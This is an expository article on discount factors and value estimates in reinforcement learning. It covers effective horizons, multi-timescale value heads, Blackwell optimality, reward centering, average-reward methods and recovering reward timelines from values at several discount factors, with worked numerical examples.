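# Value Estimates at Several Timescales in Reinforcement Learning, and What They Mean for Long-Horizon Agents

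## What is a value function, and what does the discount factor do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. Most agents judge a situation by a single estimate of the reward still to come, in which distant rewards count for less than near ones. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast a reward's weight shrinks with delay. Some researchers have built agents that keep several estimates of future reward for the same situation, each with its own γ.

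### A column of five cells

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a small task with five cells in a column. The agent starts in one of the three inner cells (A, B and C, from top to bottom) and moves up or down one cell on each step. The run ends when the agent reaches either end cell. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

The cell where the agent stands is the state, and the move is the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and one run from start to finish is an episode. The agent isn't told which move is correct, so it has to try moves and see what reward they earn. Some tasks, such as controlling a refinery, have no natural end. Sutton and Barto (2018) call these continuing tasks in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook. They also advise designers to reward only the outcome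 they want, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. But a reward for winning arrives many moves after the choices that led to the win, so the agent uses value estimates to credit those early choices.

The discounted return at step t is the sum of the rewards that follow, each multiplied by γ once per step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + γ³rₜ₊₄ + …

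Here rₜ₊₁ is the undiscounted reward for the agent's next action. The state value V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

In the column, the best policy always moves down. With γ = 0.9, the values of C, B and A under that policy are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. In cell B, moving down has a Q-value of 0.9 and moving up has a Q-value of 0.729, because the detour adds two steps before the reward. If γ is 0, only the final move from C has any value, so the values don't help an agent in A or B choose a move. If γ is 1, both moves in B have a value of 1, because the agent can go up, come back and still get the full reward. A discount factor slightly below 1 therefore also mildly favours shorter routes. With γ = 0.99, as Murphy calculates, a reward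 of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

The choice of γ can also change which outcome the agent pursues. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) describe a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn. The return on the right is 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.5 this is 12.5, so the agent should go right. At both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 it is only 4.5, so the agent should go left. At 0.1, discounting shrinks the gain of 50 to 5, while at 0.9 the later loss cancels most of the gain. The right branch has the higher return only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

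### Learning a value from the next value

Take the first reward out of the return, and what remains is γ times the return from the next step. Averaging over the randomness in the policy and the environment, which E denotes, then gives the Bellman equation:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ(rₜ₊₂ + γrₜ₊₃ + …) = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

V(s) = E[rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ | sₜ = s] = E[rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s]

The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The derivation depends on each step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by the same factor, γ. If the weights fell along some other curve, the weighted sum of the rewards after the first would not be a fixed multiple of the return from the next step, and the relation would fail.

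Temporal-difference learning turns the Bellman equation into a learning rule. After each step, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent's estimates are 0.3 for cell B and 0.6 for cell C, and it moves from B to C without earning a reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The temporal-difference error is the target minus the old estimate, or 0.24. If the agent corrects half of this error, its new estimate for B is 0.42. Over many episodes, the reward at the bottom of the column raises the estimates for the cells above it, one cell at a time.

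Bootstrapping means updating an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. Sutton and Barto illustrate its appeal with a drive home from work. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip, reaches the car five minutes later, sees rain, and now expects another 35 minutes. A temporal-difference learner, which bootstraps, can immediately correct the first guess towards 40, while a Monte Carlo learner waits for the actual outcome and can correct it only on arrival, after 43 minutes. Waiting for the outcome is impossible in a task that never ends, and in a random environment the rewards from a full run are a noisy target. Intermediate methods add up the rewards from several steps and use an estimate for the rest.

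Bootstrapping's weakness is that the target may be wrong. If the estimate for C is too high, part of that error passes to the estimate for B. Temporal-difference learning still provably converges to the correct values if the policy is fixed, each state has its own table entry, and the step sizes are suitable. With a neural network in place of the table, the estimates can diverge, as Murphy notes.

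Many agents combine an actor, which holds the policy and chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates the values the actor learns from. The actor learns from an action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the actor's usual behaviour in that state. In cell B, under the best policy, moving up has an advantage of 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The temporal-difference error is a rough one-step estimate of the advantage, so the error of 0.24 above both raises the critic's estimate for B and makes the actor more likely to move down from there. Errors in the critic's values, and the effects of the γ used to define them, therefore influence the agent's behaviour through the advantage estimates.

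### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

If the agent earns a reward of 1 on every step forever, its discounted return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the return is 100, the same as the agent would earn in 100 steps without discounting. Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon and interpret it as roughly the number of future steps whose rewards substantially affect the return.

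| γ | Effective horizon | Weight at 10 steps | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps | Steps that hold 99% of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 4,603 |

The effective horizon is a soft limit. A reward exactly that far away keeps a little over a third of its weight, and all the rewards beyond it together hold more than a third of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to include all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. The last column of the table uses this definition with ε = 0.01. Under either definition, rewards far beyond the horizon have almost no weight. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward 1,000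 steps away would have to be astronomically large to affect what the agent does now.

Discounting applies per step, so the same γ can cover different lengths of real time in different tasks. If an agent acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 gives it an effective horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. If each step is one move in a long negotiation, 20 steps may cover days.

### Why discount at all

Textbooks give different kinds of reasons for training an agent on discounted reward, even when people care about the total reward. Some have to do with the task itself, while others have to do only with making learning easier.

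The plainest is arithmetic. In a continuing task the undiscounted sum can be infinite for good and bad policies alike, and then it cannot rank them. Any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. (Maximising the average reward per step is another way out, and it needs no discount factor.)

Discounting also guarantees convergence. When the rules of the environment are known, value iteration finds the best values by repeatedly applying a version of the Bellman equation to every state. Each pass, or sweep, shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Cutting that error to a hundredth takes at most 44 sweeps with γ = 0.9, but up to 4,603 with γ = 0.999. This is one of several signs that large discount factors make learning harder.

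Discounting also reduces noise. The further ahead a return reaches, the more chance events it includes, and the harder it is to tell what a single action contributed. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explicitly uses γ for this purpose. Its stated objective is the undiscounted total reward, and γ is only a setting of the algorithm, which lowers the variance of the training signal but biases it. The bias is small if an action's effect on rewards has faded after about 1/(1 − γ) steps. In experiments with a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, γ between 0.99 and 0.995 worked best. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so these values give a horizon of one to two seconds, in episodes that could last twenty. A badly placed foot presumably shows its consequences within a second or two, so discounting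 later rewards did little harm. It would have done more harm for an action whose main effect came ten seconds later.

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that for several temporal-difference methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularization term to the training loss, a penalty used to stop a model from fitting noise in a small sample. In the paper's experiments, the benefit of a lower γ varied with the amount of data, its distribution, and how quickly the agent's experience moved through the different states. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that discounting biases the objective, but practitioners accept the bias because training converges better.

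Other reasons for discounting come from the problem itself. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) mentions uncertainty about the future, the apparent preference of people and animals for immediate rewards, and the interest that early money can earn. To make the uncertainty exact, suppose the episode has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. The agent then survives k steps with probability γᵏ, and its expected undiscounted reward equals the discounted sum it would collect if the episode never ended. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states this equivalence for every policy, state and action. Under this interpretation, the effective horizon is also the average number of steps before the episode ends. The equivalence assumes that the risk is known and constant, and an agent unsure of the risk would have reason to discount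 along a different curve.

In practice, one γ has to serve all these purposes. An engineer who picks 0.99 because training is unstable at 0.999 also makes a reward 1,000 steps away worth almost nothing, perhaps without meaning to.

### Several timescales, for two different purposes

An agent with several discount factors might avoid that problem. Researchers have proposed two versions of this idea, which are easy to confuse. Fedus and colleagues worked on both and listed them as separate contributions.

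One proposal uses the extra timescales to help the agent learn. A neural network turns what the agent observes into internal features, and several outputs, or heads, use those features to predict the value for different γ. The agent still chooses its actions using only the head with its usual discount factor. Training the other heads is an auxiliary task. To predict rewards at many distances into the future, the network may have to learn features that it would not need for a single prediction. Because the agent's objective stays the same, comparing its scores with and without the extra heads can show whether they help.

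The other proposal replaces the objective the agent acts on. The agent combines the heads' values and chooses actions by the result, which changes how much a delayed reward weighs in its decisions. For example, an equal mixture of γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999 gives a reward 10 steps away a weight of 0.67 and one 100 steps away a weight of 0.45. No single discount factor can produce both weights, because one that matched the mixture at 10 steps would give a weight of only 0.02 at 100. With enough heads and the right weights, a mixture can approximate hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls fast at first and slowly later. A higher score is weaker evidence for this proposal, because it also needs an argument that the new weighting is the right thing to maximise.

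The same network can do both jobs at once, which makes them easy to confuse. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines values for a fixed set of discount factors to approximate a general discount curve, and also credits the joint prediction with producing richer features. If such an agent improves, its score alone doesn't show which of the two was responsible. Fedus and colleagues tested this on a set of Atari games with two agents that learned the same set of values. One acted on the hyperbolic combination of those values and the other on an ordinary exponential value. Their scores did not differ significantly, which suggests that the gain over the single-γ agent came from the effect of joint prediction on learning.

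Samiei and colleagues isolate the effect of acting on several timescales from the effect of learning better shared features. Their agent stores a separate table of Q-values for each of ten discount factors, from 0.5 to 1, so the timescales share no features. It acts on a weighted mixture of the tables, and a small network learns from undiscounted returns how much weight to give each table in each state.

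## Where does a single discount factor fail, and why not simply discount less?

Samiei and colleagues built their mixture agent because the best discount factor, γ, varied by task. Two small decision problems, which they call forks, show how γ affects behaviour.

### Two forks and a grid world

In the hazard fork, the left branch gives 10 immediately and the right branch gives 0, 50 and −50 in turn, so the right branch is worth more only when γ is between about 0.276 and 0.724. In the jackpot fork, the left branch again gives 10 immediately, but the right branch gives 200 after a delay that multiplies it by γ⁴. The right branch is worth more when 200γ⁴ exceeds 10, which requires γ above about 0.473 (Samiei and colleagues round this to 0.5).

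Suppose an agent meets each fork once and knows all the rewards exactly. The last column adds up what it collects, without discounting.

| γ | Hazard fork: left against right | Jackpot fork: left against right | Total reward collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 against 4.5, goes left | 10 against 0.02, goes left | 20 |
| 0.4 | 10 against 12, goes right | 10 against 5.12, goes left | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 against 12, goes right | 10 against 25.92, goes right | 200 |
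| 0.9 | 10 against 4.5, goes left | 10 against 131.22, goes right | 210 |

Looking further ahead can make the agent do worse. At γ = 0.4, the discounted gain of 50 is large enough to attract the agent, but the loss of 50 one step later is discounted too much to deter it. But if the aim is the largest total, every γ above 0.724 leads to the right choice in both forks, so these examples don't show that an agent needs more than one discount factor.

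The grid-world experiments are a bigger problem for a single γ, because the best value depended on how the rewards were arranged. Samiei and colleagues scattered 40 rewards, worth 1 each, around two centres at opposite ends of a grid. They trained agents with nine effective horizons from 2 to 512 steps, plus one with γ = 1, and scored all of them on undiscounted reward. When the rewards lay close to the two centres (a standard deviation of 1 to 5), the best agent had γ = 0.938, a horizon of about 16 steps. When the rewards lay further apart (6 to 10), the best γ was 0.969, a horizon of about 32. Longer horizons also did better when each cluster held fewer rewards.

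The best horizon differed even more between tasks. It was 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered rewards, anywhere from 32 to 512 for reaching a goal while avoiding lava, and 128 for a four-room maze with a large reward that expired. γ = 1 was not among the best settings for any of the three, although an agent with γ = 1 tries to maximise undiscounted reward and, with perfect values, no other setting could have beaten it. One likely reason is that an undiscounted agent gains nothing by reaching a reward sooner. In the column of five cells, both moves from B had a value of 1 when γ was 1, and small estimation errors decide the move in such a tie. Another likely reason is that the agents' tables recorded only position and direction, so an agent could not tell from its state which rewards it had already taken. These are small mazes with five to ten random seeds per setting, and the exact horizons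 probably won't carry over to other problems.

### Why large discount factors are hard to learn

With γ slightly below 1, the agent still prefers shorter routes, and hardly any relevant reward falls beyond its horizon. This would often solve the problem if the agent could compute its values exactly, but it has to learn them, and learning gets harder in several ways as γ rises.

One is the sheer size of the values. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, split the discounted value of a state into three parts:

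V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + h(s) + e(s)

Here r̄ is the policy's average reward per step, and h(s) measures how much more reward than average the agent collects after starting in s. The last term, e(s), vanishes as γ approaches 1. The formula applies when the agent's long-run average reward doesn't depend on where it starts. Their example is a loop of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and nothing for the other two moves, so the average reward is 1.

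| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 2.22 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 2.10 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 2.02 |

To choose between actions, an agent needs only the differences between their values. These differences barely change with γ, while the part the values share, r̄/(1 − γ), grows tenfold between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a 1% error in the value of A is half the gap between A and B. A neural network has to learn the large shared part for every state, and its errors there can hide the differences. Adding a constant to the rewards causes the same problem. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that adding x to every reward adds x/(1 − γ) to every value and leaves the best policy unchanged.

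Discounting less also makes returns noisier. If every reward carries independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the discounted return is σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9, 50σ² at 0.99 and 500σ² at 0.999. An agent that averages complete returns therefore needs about ten times as many runs for the same precision each time the horizon grows tenfold. Researchers have long known about this trade-off between noise and bias. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2000, reposted in 2025) plotted it for a three-state problem, where a larger discount parameter made the estimated direction of improvement noisier but less biased.

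Bootstrapping reduces this noise, but it also passes on errors. If every target is too high by 0.1, the values end up too high by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.999. Learning also slows down as γ approaches 1, as the count of value-iteration sweeps showed earlier. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites methods for unknown environments whose worst-case complexity bounds grow roughly with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies these bounds by about a thousand. A typical problem may be much easier.

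In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for four standard algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on 15 simulated robot tasks with no fixed end. They scored each algorithm by its average reward per step at the end of training, so discounting less brought the training objective closer to the score. Performance still fell in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, though in some by less than 1%. In the version of the Humanoid walking task that reset automatically when the robot was about to fall, the four algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over random behaviour. The main exception was Swimmer, where the advantage of TD3 and SAC grew to about eight times its former size, while DDPG lost most of its advantage. So 0.99 can also be much too low, and the right setting depends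 on both the task and the algorithm.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports the same trade-off in a very different task, where an agent adjusts a setting of an evolutionary algorithm. Larger discount factors covered more of the task but made training less stable.

Some of the damage is repairable. Naik and colleagues subtract a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, which they call reward centering. The temporal-difference error becomes

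δ = r − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r̄ is now the running estimate and s′ is the next state. The large common part mostly disappears from the values, and in the three-state loop the value of A becomes 1.07 at γ = 0.9 and 1.01 at γ = 0.99. On their small problems, the agent could then use discount factors very close to 1 without losing performance in the long run.

Wan and colleagues found a weaker effect on larger tasks. Centering improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm they tried, and average gains across the robot tasks ranged from 9% for PPO to 158% for SAC. Nearly all of SAC's gain came from Swimmer, without which its average is about 7%. Performance still declined at large discount factors, though less sharply than without centering. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) notes the same remaining decline in some tasks. Centering removes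 only the common part of the values, so this decline would be expected if noise and bootstrapping errors also matter.

### Shorter horizons as protection against overfitting

If values under large discount factors are hard to learn, an agent that uses a smaller one may behave better even when judged by the larger one. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) formalised this idea by separating the discount factor used to evaluate the agent, γₑ, from the one it plans with, γ. The agent estimates a model of its environment from limited data, computes the best policy for that model using γ, and is then scored in the real environment using γₑ.

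A planner with a small γ has fewer policies to choose from. At γ = 0 the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so with known rewards and no ties only one policy can be optimal, whatever the agent estimates about the rest of the environment. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some possible environment, and those that already were remain so. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, it is more likely that one will look good only because of noise in the data, just as a curve with too many parameters can fit noise.

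Jiang and colleagues turned this into an upper limit on how much value the agent can lose. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ)/[(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n)]

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of samples for each action in each state, and N is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second term is the loss from planning with a wrong model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. An intermediate γ is therefore generally best, and the best γ rises as data accumulate.

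The bound is very loose. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the term for using the wrong discount factor is 90R by itself, although no policy can earn more than 100R. The bound explains why an intermediate γ might be best, but an engineer can't use it to choose one.

Jiang and colleagues found the predicted pattern in experiments on 1,000 random problems with 10 states each. They scored policies with γₑ = 0.99, but with 5 to 50 short runs of data the best planning γ averaged only 0.4 to 0.65, rising with the amount of data. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from planning, performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every sample size. They also varied the search depth of a planner that samples possible futures from an accurate simulator. An intermediate depth scored best, and the best depth grew with the number of samples. The problem therefore remains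 even with a perfect simulator if the agent can sample only a limited number of futures.

Amit and colleagues found a related effect when an agent learns values without a model. Temporal-difference learning with γ gives the same result as learning with a larger γₑ, rescaled rewards and step sizes, and an added penalty of λV(s)², where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ). Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to λ = 0.05. The penalty pulls large value estimates towards zero, which can suppress errors, but it acts only on states that appear in the data. This fits their finding that a lower γ helped most when data were scarce, covered the states evenly, and came from an agent that moved slowly through them. On simulated robots, a γ of about 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps.

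Later work interprets the same change in other ways. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* shows that planning with a lower γ is equivalent to blending the estimated model with one in which every action leads to a random state. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is like keeping it at 0.99 but assuming that each step has a 9% chance of moving the agent to a random state. Because that chance is the same for every action, the choice between actions depends only on what happens in the other 91% of cases.

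*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. It proves that a lower γ gives the same values as assuming the worst case among a set of possible models. This caution can help even when data are plentiful, so a short horizon might be better for reasons other than reducing overfitting. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that can't observe everything relevant, and relates the best horizon to the structure of the environment.

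This suggests that γ could vary within a task. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose a γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. The simplest approach, training the network to minimize temporal-difference error, fails because the network can reduce the error by lowering γ, which makes the target depend less on an uncertain later value. In a version that checked the error on held-out data, γ averaged 0.9, its minimum, in all three reported environments. *AdaGamma* therefore trains the network to match returns over several steps, computed with a separate reference γ. With this change, SAC's score on Humanoid rose from 5,371 to 6,908. The method also beat ordinary SAC in a four-week trial on a recommender system at JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company.

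The evidence supports a short horizon as a sensible response to poor estimates, but it doesn't support valuing later rewards less. Jiang and colleagues evaluated their agents with γₑ = 0.99, and Amit and colleagues evaluated their robots on undiscounted reward. In both cases, using a smaller γ produced higher scores from the available data.

### When the best policy stops changing

An agent can behave as if it cared fully about the future even with γ below 1. In the hazard fork, going left is best for every γ above 0.724. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has some γ below 1 above which the same policy is always best. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains, the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, with one policy best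 throughout each. The hazard fork has three segments (left, right, left) and the jackpot fork has two.

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. It is 0.724 for the hazard fork and 0.473 for the jackpot fork. An agent with γ = 0.1 also goes left in the hazard fork, but only because it discounts both the 50 and the −50 so heavily. If the last reward were 0 instead of −50, that agent would still go left and miss a gain of 40.

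A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible average reward, which is the reward per step in the long run, but a policy with the highest average reward isn't always Blackwell optimal. Suppose the hazard fork happens once and the agent earns nothing afterwards. Going left earns 10 in total and going right earns 0, yet both average zero over an endless future. The two choices therefore tie on average reward, but only going left is Blackwell optimal. The same tie occurs whenever policies differ only by a one-off gain or loss.

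*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) gives a method based on the threshold. Anyone who knows a number above it can solve an ordinary discounted problem with that number as γ and get a policy that is also best on average. Such a number is easy to find in the forks, but in general the threshold depends on details of the environment that a learning agent doesn't know. It can also be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite problems, built by mathematicians to be difficult, with n states and random transitions, in which the effective horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2 to the power n/3. By that formula, 30 states could need a horizon of about a thousand steps, and 60 states about a million. Finding a policy that only has the best average reward can require a much shorter horizon. In games without randomness, that horizon grows no faster than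 the cube of the number of states, for rewards of a given size.

Even a γ above the threshold helps only if the agent can learn the values accurately enough to tell which action is better. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) points out that discount factors close to 1 work well when the gap between the best action and the next best is large. When the gap is small, which can happen over long horizons, approximate values may rank the actions wrongly, so discounting less can produce worse behaviour even when it is right in principle.

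### How averaging removes the discount factor

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue, more radically, that discounting doesn't define a proper goal in continuing tasks with approximate values.

The usual definition calls a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can store a separate action for each state. But a neural network of limited size can't represent every policy, and it may not be able to represent an optimal one. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better in some states and another better elsewhere, and the definition provides no way to choose between them. Ranking them requires combining each policy's values across states into a single number, which means deciding how much each state matters.

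A natural choice is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it. Let d(s) be the long-run fraction of time that a policy spends in state s, and let J be the average of the policy's discounted values with these weights:

J = Σ d(s)V(s)

By the Bellman equation, each V(s) is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Now average both sides over d. The expected next reward averages to r̄, the policy's average reward per step. If the current state follows the distribution d, so does the next state, because d describes the long run. The average value of the next state is therefore J again:

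J = r̄ + γJ, and so J = r̄/(1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so a policy with a higher average reward has a higher J for any γ below 1. Naik and colleagues add that the result holds for any discount curve that is the same in every state and whose weights have a finite sum. A fixed mixture of discount factors below 1 is such a curve, so by this measure it ranks policies the same way a single γ does.

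The hazard fork shows how strange this can look. Suppose both branches take three steps and lead back to the fork, so that going left earns 10, 0, 0 over and over, and going right earns 0, 50, −50. With γ = 0.5, the values along the way are:

| Policy | At the fork | One step later | Two steps later | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 11.43 | 2.86 | 5.71 | 6.67 |
| Always right | 14.29 | 28.57 | −42.86 | 0 |

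The averages match the formula. Going left earns 10/3 per step, and dividing by 1 − 0.5 gives 6.67, while going right earns 0 per step. But at the fork, going right has a discounted value of 14.29 and going left has 11.43, so the agent goes right. Always going right has the higher discounted value in all five states of this problem, including those on the left branch. Its average is still lower because each policy's average covers only the states that the policy visits, and an agent that always goes left never reaches the state just before the −50.

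Despite this result, discounting can still lead to poor choices, because ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, which does not in general maximise J. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps to return to the start, waiting doubles the average reward, but an agent that compares discounted values waits only when 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above 0.84.

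The result does show that discounting adds nothing to the objective in a continuing task where all periods matter equally. In such a task, γ is a setting of the learning algorithm, and engineers should judge it by the average reward it produces. But the paper's title claims more than the derivation supports. Ranking policies by their discounted value from a fixed starting point is also a valid optimisation problem, with different answers for different γ. Naik and colleagues reject it because it gives too much weight to the early part of an agent's life. That objection is reasonable for an agent that runs a warehouse for years, but less convincing when the agent might stop working at any time or when early rewards can earn interest.

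The argument also does not apply to tasks with a natural end. Their total reward is finite, so it can be the objective without discounting, as it often is in training language models.

### Average-reward methods in 2025 and 2026

An agent can also maximise the average reward directly. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes the oldest algorithm that does this, R-learning, which dates from 1993. The agent estimates its average reward, r̄, and learns from how far each reward, r, lies above or below it. The target for an action is r − r̄ plus the best Q-value in the next state, with no γ. The values stay small, as they do with reward centering, and the designer doesn't have to choose a horizon.

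Looking far ahead remains difficult without a γ below 1. An update no longer has to shrink the largest error by a fixed factor, so the standard proof of convergence fails and researchers need other arguments. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes significant recent progress on efficient algorithms and on guarantees for limited data, but also many fundamental statistical questions that are still open.

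In environments with points of no return, one policy can have several long-run average rewards, but the derivation of J = r̄/(1 − γ) assumed only one. In one simulated task, for example, a hopping robot that falls over can't get up again, so its average depends on whether it ever falls. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) tackles such problems by breaking them into a hierarchy of parts. The harmonic-mean paper extends average-reward learning to actions that take different amounts of time.

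Average-reward versions of popular deep learning algorithms also exist. Wan and colleagues list four papers from 2021 to 2024 that introduced such versions and reported better results than discounted ones on simulated robots. The methods' inventors made those comparisons themselves, and general practice has hardly changed. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still described a fixed γ of 0.99 or 0.995 as typical.

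Changing the objective would also leave some failures in continuing tasks unsolved. When Wan and colleagues removed all resets, none of their four algorithms learned reasonable behaviour in most runs of three of the five tasks. In one of these tasks, a robot had to stand up from the floor, and DDPG stayed for long periods in a small set of poor positions. Occasional random resets helped by moving the robot to other positions. An agent that never finds the better states can't learn their value under any objective. Even where average-reward learning succeeds, the average contains no information about when rewards arrive.

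## What do several value estimates reveal that one does not?

A discounted value combines the size and timing of future rewards in one number. A small reward soon can have the same value as a large reward much later. An agent that stores only that value can't distinguish the two cases, but it often can if it stores values at several discount factors.

### Recovering a delay and a size from two values

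Suppose an agent expects a single reward of 10 after a delay of 20 steps. The reward's value is 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.22, at γ = 0.9, and 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.18, at γ = 0.99. Every reward in the table has the same value at γ = 0.9.

| Size of reward | Delay in steps | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Ratio of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 3.49 | 10 | 1.22 | 3.15 | 0.386 |
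| 10 | 20 | 1.22 | 8.18 | 0.149 |
| 82.3 | 40 | 1.22 | 55.0 | 0.022 |

For a reward of size R after d steps, the two values are R × 0.9ᵈ and R × 0.99ᵈ. Dividing one by the other cancels R, so the ratio depends only on the delay:

1.22/8.18 = 0.149 = (0.9/0.99)ᵈ, and so d = ln 0.149 / ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 20

Once the agent knows the delay, it can undo the discounting and find the size: 8.18/0.99²⁰ = 10.

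Estimating the delay from two values works better when their discount factors are far apart. A 1% error in one of the values moves the estimate by about a tenth of a step when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.99, but by about a whole step when they are 0.98 and 0.99.

The calculation also assumes only one reward. A reward of 3.15 after 10 steps followed by a reward of 7.97 after 40 steps produces the same two values, 1.22 and 8.18, so the ratio would wrongly imply a single reward after 20 steps. A third discount factor separates these cases. At γ = 0.95, the single reward has a value of 3.58 and the pair 2.91.

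### From a set of values to a timeline of rewards

More discount factors can distinguish more complicated futures. Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards the agent expects after 0, 1, 2 and more steps of delay, up to some last step T. The value at discount factor γᵢ is

Vᵢ = r₀ + γᵢr₁ + γᵢ²r₂ + … + γᵢᵀr_T

With n discount factors there are n such equations. In matrix form they are V = Lr, where V is the list of values, r is the timeline of expected rewards, and row i of the matrix L is 1, γᵢ, γᵢ² and so on.

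*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano et al., 2025) builds on the fact that this is a discrete Laplace transform. For each decay rate s, a Laplace transform multiplies a function of time by e⁻ˢᵗ and adds up the result over all times t. Setting γ = e⁻ˢ turns each sum into a discounted value. The transform loses no information, so the values at all discount factors between 0 and 1 determine the whole timeline. If rewards can arrive at only T + 1 different delays, T + 1 different discount factors are enough, because L is then an invertible square matrix.

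The timeline contains only expected rewards. A certain reward of 10 has the same value at every discount factor as an even chance of 20 or nothing at the same time step. The values must also all be for the same policy. In the hazard fork, the best branch depends on γ. If each head estimated the value of the branch that is best at its own γ, the resulting timeline would mix rewards from both branches, although the agent can take only one.

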